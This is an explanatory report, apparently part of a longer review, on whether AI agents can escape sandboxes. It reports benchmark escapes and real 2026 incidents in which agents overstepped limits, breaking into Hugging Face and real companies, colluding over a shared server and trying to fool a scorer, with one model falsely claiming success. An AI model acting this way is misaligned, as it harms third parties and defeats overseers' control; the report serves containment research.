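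AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route for the attacker. To solve it, a model had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost and time of a run as $168 and 15.4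 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' stronger protections. Automatic defences ran on the machines, but no security team responded to alerts. A misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to have to break in first. The misconfiguration matters less for containment than for attacks from outside, since a confined agent already starts inside its operator's network, although usually behind tighter rules. The missing security team matters more, since a team that acted promptly on an alert could have cut short those 15 hours of free experiment.

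### Abilities outside security

If these results came from an ability specific to hacking, we would expect hacking to have improved faster than ordinary programming. One way to compare them is by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security reports that METR's estimate for software engineering over about the same period was 4.2 months. By this measure, hacking had not improved faster than programming.

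Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend for hacking. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks behind AISI's estimate, so those tasks could no longer measure how far above the trend the models were. Equally hard tests of hacking and programming on the same models would be needed to determine whether their hacking had also outpaced their programming.

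The models' developers attribute the gains in flaw-finding to general progress. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from better coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI takes a similar view of the wider trend. AISI does not share the motive a company might have to describe a dangerous ability as an accident.

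Gradual progress could take a model from two Firefox exploits to 181 because an exploit consists of many steps that all have to work. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will complete 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Real models can recover from some errors, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a nearly impossible task into a routine one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, likewise thinks that Mythos Preview crossed a threshold, and that its larger size and the time since earlier models explain the advance without a break in the trend.

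Some abilities that have little to do with security have also improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of spatial reasoning in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Someone judging by a model from early 2026 would therefore have underestimated what models could do by the autumn in spatial reasoning as well as hacking.

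AI agents' performance on research work at OpenAI is more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks from its researchers without further human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and produced sloppy work that people had to check closely.

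The 25% looks like strong evidence that AI's abilities are uneven when compared with the Zero Energy result. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, broke into a hardened network in every run it finished. At about the same time, OpenAI's agents were failing three-quarters of the tasks in one branch of ordinary programming.

### Why the scales do not match

That comparison is hard to interpret because the two tasks have different standards for success. A model solves Zero Energy if it recovers one particular piece of data, even if it first spends hours on methods that fail. Code that serves models has to be correct, fast and acceptable to the engineers who will maintain it. An agent might be equally skilled at both tasks and still succeed far more often at the one that requires only one good result.

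The choice of tasks also affects the percentages. AISI sets the same task for every model, while OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in those decisions could explain part of the improvement since March. Such changes could also hide improvement, if researchers give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust.

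Token budgets affect these comparisons as much as the choice of tasks does. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research company, in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that time horizons for hacking had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than Mythos Preview's estimated lead over its trend. Anyone who compares a hacking test run with a large token budget to a test of another skill run with a small one could therefore find a large gap caused only by the difference in budget.

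The measure Morris and colleagues proposed avoids some of these problems by expressing every score relative to the spread of human scores, but it requires a group of people to take the same test. AISI's estimate that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours doesn't show how much experts differ, so it can't be used to rank a model among them. Epoch AI's measure, months ahead of the trend, doesn't require human scores, but it compares hacking only with earlier hacking, and a skill can be far ahead of its own trend while still being weaker than the model's other skills.

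Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not clearly trail the best closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. A larger gap in hacking might have suggested that the closed models owed their hacking ability to something special. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag had averaged only four months since January, but it corresponded to eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year, so eight points would normally take nearly seven months. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on the furniture test.

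AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. When a model got stuck in a network, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The same uncertainty affects any claim that hacking is a separate ability, because attacking a network requires both.

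### A lead over some skills

The evidence that flaw-finding has run ahead of particular skills is much stronger than the evidence that it has run ahead of everything else. Models in 2026 can write exploits that used to take experts days or weeks, yet agents still fail at much of the routine engineering at OpenAI and have poor judgement about research. Differences between tests probably don't explain all of that gap. But the same models are strong at programming and reasoning, and their hacking ability seems to have grown out of those skills. No AI yet exists that can break into computers but is mediocre at nearly everything else. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as strong across the board and strikingly capable at security.

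The best explanation of the 2026 results is that general progress made models capable enough for their exploits to start working, perhaps with some extra gain in hacking skill specifically. A developer that improves an agent's programming, reasoning and persistence will therefore probably also make it better at attacking its sandbox, even if nobody trains it to hack. This means an operator who replaces an agent with one that programs better needs to test the sandbox again.

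The problem will also spread beyond the companies that build the most advanced models. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 also turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it as an agent in whatever sandbox they have.

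## Do containers and virtual machines hold when an AI is told to break out?

An operator can test a sandbox by putting an agent inside it and telling the agent to get out. This tests whether the agent can escape, but not whether it would try unasked. In 2026 tests, AI models escaped from containers with known weaknesses and from an ordinary virtual machine. No model escaped from Firecracker by itself, but researchers working with a model later broke out of it in a laboratory.

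### Containers with a planted weakness

The most systematic test is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and AISI. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent has a command line inside a container that runs inside a virtual machine. A file on the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a short secret text. An agent that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, which keeps it away from the testers' computers.

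The agent succeeds only if it submits the exact secret text. This rule matters because some models claimed to have escaped when they had not. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed attempts that Marchand and colleagues checked for false claims.

The testers planted a weakness in every container, each with an existing exploit. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the runtime, which starts and runs containers, or in its settings, and six are in the kernel. Some are misconfigurations, such as a container with administrator's powers over its host. Others are flaws made public between 2016 and 2024 that up-to-date systems no longer have. A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. Two other experts graded them independently, and their grades were mostly within one level of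 the first expert's.

| Level | Tasks | Time for a professional | Typical weakness | Escapes by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Obvious misconfiguration | Nearly always |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Too many privileges | Nearly always |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Published flaw, or a privilege that is harder to abuse | 40% of runs |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Published flaw that takes research to exploit | Never |
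| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Flaw that takes deep knowledge of the system | Never |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers told the model that it was in a container and had permission to break out. They also told it where the secret was, but not what the weakness was. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 16%.

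Marchand and colleagues soon updated these results by testing five newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. One of these models, Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs (84%), and the other 14 failed because it crashed its own sandbox.

The update reports a rise from 56% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Mythos Preview. But elsewhere Marchand and colleagues give 49% for Opus 4.5, counting all of its runs with 2.5 million tokens and no hints. They don't state which runs the 56% covers, but it may be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 is 56%. The 100% for Mythos Preview is measured that way, so comparing it with the 49% would exaggerate the gain. Counted by runs, the rise is from 49% to 84%, and some of it may come from Mythos Preview's token budget, which was 40 times as large.

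### Budgets, hints and refusals

With larger budgets, the newer models' success rate rose steadily to 100% on the easier tasks but levelled off on the harder ones. Much of the levelling off came from crashes, after which an agent could do nothing more, so Marchand and colleagues do not conclude that the models had reached the limit of their skill.

The type of weakness in a container affects whether an agent gains more from one long attempt or many short ones. In one task, the container had a privilege that let it read the host's files, and successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens. The agent apparently had to do a certain amount of work before it could escape. In another task, the host's running programs were visible from inside the container, and successful runs varied widely in length, which suggests that success depended more on luck. An operator who cuts every run short might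 therefore prevent the first escape, but an agent with enough fresh starts could still manage the second.

Marchand and colleagues also ran the tasks with a hint that named the weakness. In runs of under 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so much of their early effort must have gone into finding the weakness. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. They suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while it searched, and that the hint narrowed its search too soon. So hiding the details of a sandbox mostly delays a breakout. A model doesn't need the hint if it can identify an outdated kernel from inside and remembers that version's flaws.

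A low score can also reflect unwillingness. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, although it is newer than GPT-5. About 46% of its runs contained some form of refusal, often a demand for authorisation, and it usually gave up early. Its score is therefore a poor guide to what it could do for someone who got it to keep working. Marchand and colleagues raised another possible explanation, that changes in training had weakened its skills as an agent.

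### Weaknesses nobody planted

While building the test, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four unintended ways. Two escapes used well-known default login details that still worked on the virtual machine, even though the builders were security researchers who expected an attack. The other two used old kernel flaws different from the ones the tasks were about. These accidents resemble real containment failures more closely than the planted weaknesses do.

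The test cannot show whether a correctly configured, fully patched container would hold. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI's summary of the first results, stresses that every escape used a weakness that was already public. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, gives some evidence about better sandboxes. An outside tester found an early version highly capable of escaping through known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and modern patches, the model found no new exploit. Its performance in the outside tests was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a longer run might have ended differently.

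Few operators can keep a container in that condition for long. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had become public since the start of 2026, and that major distributions were slow to pass on the fixes. Only some of these vulnerabilities would help a program leave a container. An AI system from the security company XBOW found a serious kernel vulnerability in code that few people had examined, because until recently it did not run on ordinary computers. Depthfirst, another security company, warned that containers were "no longer a security boundary". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it as an extra layer.

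### An ordinary virtual machine

The August 2026 test by Trail of Bits shows that this minimum can fail. OpenAI had given the company early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. A tester told the model to break out of the kind of virtual machine they normally used to confine agents, and to read a file as proof. The virtual machine used QEMU, which simulates its devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as hypervisor. The host ran Debian 12, an older version of a Linux distribution known for stability. The model broke out three times, and the tester updated the software after each of the first two escapes.

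The host froze about an hour into the first attempt. The agent had noticed that the host's kernel contained Januscape, a flaw in KVM that had become public a few weeks earlier. Nobody had published an exploit, so the agent wrote one, but it crashed the host instead of taking control of it. The tester was confident that a little more work would have fixed the exploit and counted this as an escape, but the agent completed only the second and third escapes. It also didn't have to find Januscape. Hyunwoo Kim had already discovered the flaw and earned $250,000 from Google for it, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*.

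The tester then installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered, as a careful user would. This time the agent attacked libslirp, a library the tester had never heard of, which connects virtual machines to a network. The library's developers had already fixed two flaws in it, but Debian 12 still shipped a version with both. Only one had a CVE number, so nothing marked the other's fix as urgent. Together, the flaws let the agent read and change the host's memory.

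For the last attempt, the tester built the latest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out every feature the virtual machine did not need. The agent combined four flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. Three were zero-days when the agent found them. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognised it as a security fix. The agent also found four other vulnerabilities that it did not use in the final attack.

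All three attacks used at least one flaw that already had a fix. Installing updates promptly would have made each attack harder, but the tester could install only what Debian supplied. If a distribution waits for someone to label fixes as security fixes before shipping them, an agent that reads their source code can exploit the flaws first.

Some defences worked. The agent found a known flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux mechanism that limits which files each program may open, kept it from opening the file it needed. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not reach it because the virtual machine ran without a display. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine won't contain such an agent. Old features created needless openings elsewhere. A reader's comment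 on Schneier's post relays a QEMU maintainer's remark that one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. The maintainer thought developers should retire the feature.

One tester ran this experiment on one computer, and nobody repeated it to measure how often the agent would succeed. The tester had also switched off the host's protections against hardware flaws. The agent noticed and tried to use this, but the method was too unreliable, and the final attack did not depend on it. A more important limitation is that the agent started outside the virtual machine, on the host it was supposed to break into. The tester chose this setup so that the agent's work would survive crashes of the virtual machine. The tester accepted that the agent might cheat and planned to check any successful exploit for cheating. Even without cheating, the agent could have learned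 more about the host from there than a confined agent could.

Other work makes the result less likely to be a fluke. *MAD Bugs*, a series in which the security company Calif pairs AI models with human experts, includes an escape from QEMU and from UTM, a Mac program built on QEMU. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes using GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and finding two unknown flaws that can be combined to escape one of V8's internal sandboxes. Because people took part in both projects, the projects are stronger evidence that such flaws exist than that an agent can find them alone.

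### Firecracker

The Trail of Bits agent did not escape Firecracker, but it froze the host by using Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed. The tester considered Firecracker a much harder target, but perhaps within reach of an agent with more time.

That same month, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million to anyone who could break its sandbox, which runs a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine. Vercel's chief technology officer had already tried to break it with an open-weight model. The model didn't escape, but ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that it mapped the virtual machine's kernel, built its own virtual machine to test ideas for escaping, and wrote a program to bombard the software with unusual input.

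During Vercel's contest, Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, discovered a flaw in how a Linux host handles network traffic from its virtual machines. Yibelo's team later used the flaw, now called PwnEscape, to break out of a Firecracker virtual machine and gain full administrator rights on the host, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The flaw was not in Firecracker or KVM, but a small hypervisor still depends on the much larger kernel beneath it, which is part of the same trusted computing base. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces the error to a version of Linux from 2008, so it had gone unnoticed for 18 years.

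The team's main reasoning tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which cost less than $700 to use. Finding the flaw took three days, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. The researchers still steered the search, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed its results. The episode shows that a model can help a small team of experts find a flaw quickly and cheaply, but not that an agent inside Firecracker could have done the same without them.

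The team also achieved the complete takeover only on its own machines. On the servers that Vercel uses for its customers, the researchers showed that they could read fragments of the host's memory, Clubic reports. According to iTnews, they ran Firecracker in the laboratory with full administrator rights and without its jailer, a companion program that removes most of those rights. With the jailer in place, an attacker who took over Firecracker would still have had little access to the host. Amazon, which developed Firecracker, said the flaw did not affect its own cloud services. The researchers therefore did not show whether the full attack would work on Firecracker as Amazon intends people to run it.

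The fix again reached users unevenly. It entered the main version of Linux on 14 October, but Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* found that some distributions had not yet delivered it. Two large ones were still working on it at the end of the month. The host's operator has to install the new kernel and restart the machine, because customers can't fix the flaw from inside their virtual machines.

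### The escape that Mythos Preview was asked to make

In these tests, agents had one goal and stopped when they reached it. An earlier behavioural test at Anthropic shows what can happen after an agent gets out. The model tested was an early version of Mythos Preview that staff were already using. A simulated user gave it a secured sandbox computer and told it to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

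The model did both. The sandbox could connect to only a few approved services, but the model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access. It then emailed the researcher. Like the tests above, this part of the episode is evidence of ability, because the model did what the user had requested.

Without being asked, the model then posted details of how it had got around Anthropic's restrictions on several websites that were hard to find but open to anyone. Anthropic regards this as an attempt to show off its success and considers it more worrying than the escape. A test that recorded only whether the model escaped would have missed the posts.

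The escape was also limited. The model got past a restriction on network connections, but the sandbox computer remained separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it elsewhere. The model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so Anthropic does not describe the episode as a full escape from containment.

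Testers had asked the model to escape, but Anthropic found it using the same technique in training, where no user had asked it to. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used the internet only to complete its task, for example by downloading data that offered a shortcut. Training involves a great many episodes, so even this low rate can mean many attempts.

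### What the tests leave out

SandboxEscapeBench has no intrusion detection and no one reading logs, so the agent has no need to be discreet. Many attempts were extremely noisy. Across the longer runs, Marchand and colleagues counted 75 failures in which the agent had disabled its own environment. In 18 of them the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel. In the other 57, the agent damaged the container or the software around it. The Trail of Bits agent was noisy too. An operator who treated every crash as a possible attack would have stopped many of these attempts.

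Crashes alone would not have been a reliable warning against Mythos Preview. It escaped in 76 runs and crashed the sandbox in 14, so even an operator who permanently shut everything down at the first crash would have faced an 84% chance of an escape coming first. Those figures apply to containers with known weaknesses. Against a harder target, an agent may crash the machine many times before it succeeds, so crashes would be a much more useful warning, provided the operator investigates them. Container management software often restarts failed containers automatically, which would help the agent just as the Trail of Bits tester did by restarting the frozen host.

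A crash can also do harm without an escape. When a host freezes, every other virtual machine on it freezes too, along with any logging or monitoring that runs there. If an operator relies on that host to monitor other agents, an escape attempt that only crashes it is still a containment failure.

Nobody has measured how much the need for stealth would lower the success rates. The agents in these tests were noisy, but they had no reason to be quiet, so they may be capable of more stealth than they showed. But an agent trying to avoid attention would have to give up methods that often crash the machine, including some of the kernel attacks that the hardest tasks require.

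The agents in SandboxEscapeBench also had more information than a confined agent usually would. They had been told what kind of sandbox they were in, what lay outside it and which file to look for. They could also infer that there was a way out, because the task would make no sense without one. An agent doing ordinary work can't infer this, so it may keep trying to escape a sandbox that has no weakness it can use, or give up on one that does. The experiment with hints suggests that this kind of information matters most in short runs.

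In other respects, the tests were harder for the agent than real conditions would be. SandboxEscapeBench excluded attacks on the hypervisor, leaks through the hardware and attempts to persuade the people in charge. A real agent could try any of these, or look for a gap in the network rules, as Mythos Preview did. Marchand and colleagues also used a simple agent with no web search and no lasting memory, and they think a better-equipped one might score higher.

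## What happened when AI agents got out without being told to?

SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test measured what agents can do when told to escape. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also left their confinement while working on other tasks, and some of them broke into real companies' systems.

### From a note on a server to a break-in

The OpenAI incident began with ordinary training tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using several online documents, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory, the internal package server, fetch the documents. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it. It left a note on the server, which OpenAI quotes as "Agent seeks [filename];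 upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were writing their own.

The server was the weak point because many runs shared it and it could reach the internet. An agent could therefore contact other agents, and perhaps the outside world, without breaking out of its container.

On 26 May, agents succeeded at what the agent of 8 May had attempted, using a flaw in the server to make it send requests to the internet for them. They relied partly on tips from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run with limited web access found six Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used some to set up a relay on the platform. According to Green, the team that noticed the message board at about this time did nothing about it. On 11 June, OpenAI started training an experimental model designed to be highly persistent. Willison notes that this model could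 benefit from the messages earlier agents had left on the server.

A clearer warning came in late June during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working exploits. On 26 June, agents taking the test used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The monitoring tool had worked and the staff had understood much of what was happening, so the failure at this point was the decision not to stop the evaluation.

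The agents continued until their traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. Investigators then found an unauthorised administrator account and software that let the agents run commands on the server. OpenAI took the server offline and replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July. It also blocked the function that had let agents become administrators. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through another flaw in the server software, which OpenAI had kept in the same position.

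METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full administrator rights in the virtual machines that hosted their containers. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It went through the package server instead.

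Once online, agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material about their evaluation. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, first to read secrets from its servers and later to run commands on them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrative access across several of the company's computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

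The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR could not determine why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

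OpenAI discovered its own role after an alert on 19 July about something else. By then, agents had begun attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. One group used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take over the machine that ran it. Another group, running a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server and used them to regain administrator access. Much of the damage came after the first alert, at 12:03 UTC. By OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at about 14:43 and took over the host at 15:59, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation.

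### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag, a secret text that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, but those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

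Time may explain some of this difference, because an agent that solves its task can stop, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Either way, most of the agents on the board had no way to succeed within the rules.

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

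Of the 100 agents METR examined from the busiest time for joining, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and this interest was the main motive for around 60%. About 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more than METR's does. The two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check its classification closely. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

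The agents knew they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

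Agents also acted to help the group, even when this had little to do with their own tasks. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would help the others. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. Training had sometimes rewarded such cooperation.

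To test how much the surrounding instructions matter, OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and system prompt from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. The model was equally skilled with either set of instructions, so the prompt must have changed what it was inclined to do. With thousands of agents, though, some could still attempt such attacks even at a hundredth of the earlier rate.

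### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

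All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break anything to use it. In the first three incidents, they also got into real systems by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well Claude can find new flaws.

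The models interpreted their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, but it found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four runs. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the security company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

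An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested whether it was real and concluded that it was a full replica. It attacked neighbouring systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

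In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

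Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, clearer signs of a real network made it more likely to say that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by the original route. The model's belief in a simulation therefore explains less than it first seemed to, since the model continued even when that belief weakened. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

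Replays also suggest that the internal model's decision to stop was lucky. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken this model's restraint as a sign that more advanced models behave better. A later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident provides better evidence for that. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

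### How each barrier failed

On 20 September, OpenAI had to pause training of its latest internal model. Green recounts that the company had caught an agent using DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, to reach a remote chatbot. Many networks allow these lookups even when they block other traffic, so the agent probably used a gap in the network rules and did not need to discover a new flaw.

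| Incident | What let the agent out | Kind of failure | Did the agent think it was in a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8–13 July | Flaw in a package server that many runs shared | New flaw, made worse by the setup | No sign of it; many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Flaw in the Linux kernel, and keys left on the package server | Known flaw and setup error | Not reported |
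| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open internet connection | Setup error | Not established |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Open internet connection | Setup error | No, but it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Open internet connection | Setup error | It said so, despite strong evidence against it |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Open internet connection | Setup error | Yes for most of the run, until it recognised a real company |
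| OpenAI, 20 September | DNS lookups | Probably a setup error | Not established |

Setup errors were more common than new flaws, but the largest incident depended on new flaws. The comparison is also uneven, because an agent with an open connection does not need to look for a flaw. Anthropic's models might have found a new flaw if the partner had closed the connection.

### A warning shot or a badly run test?

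OpenAI has called the July break-in a "warning shot". Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. On this view, the incident matters because agents carried out a long attack by themselves, and other agents will soon be able to do the same.

Critics in the security industry put more blame on the operator. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, but argues that it should then have relied more on strict network isolation, separate credentials, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, considers the July incident more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks that established security practices still decide the outcome.

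OpenAI and the security companies each stand to gain from their own interpretation. OpenAI's emphasizes its models' capabilities rather than its staff's decisions, while the security companies sell the kinds of protection they found missing. METR's investigation cannot show which interpretation is right, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how good the safeguards and the company's response were.

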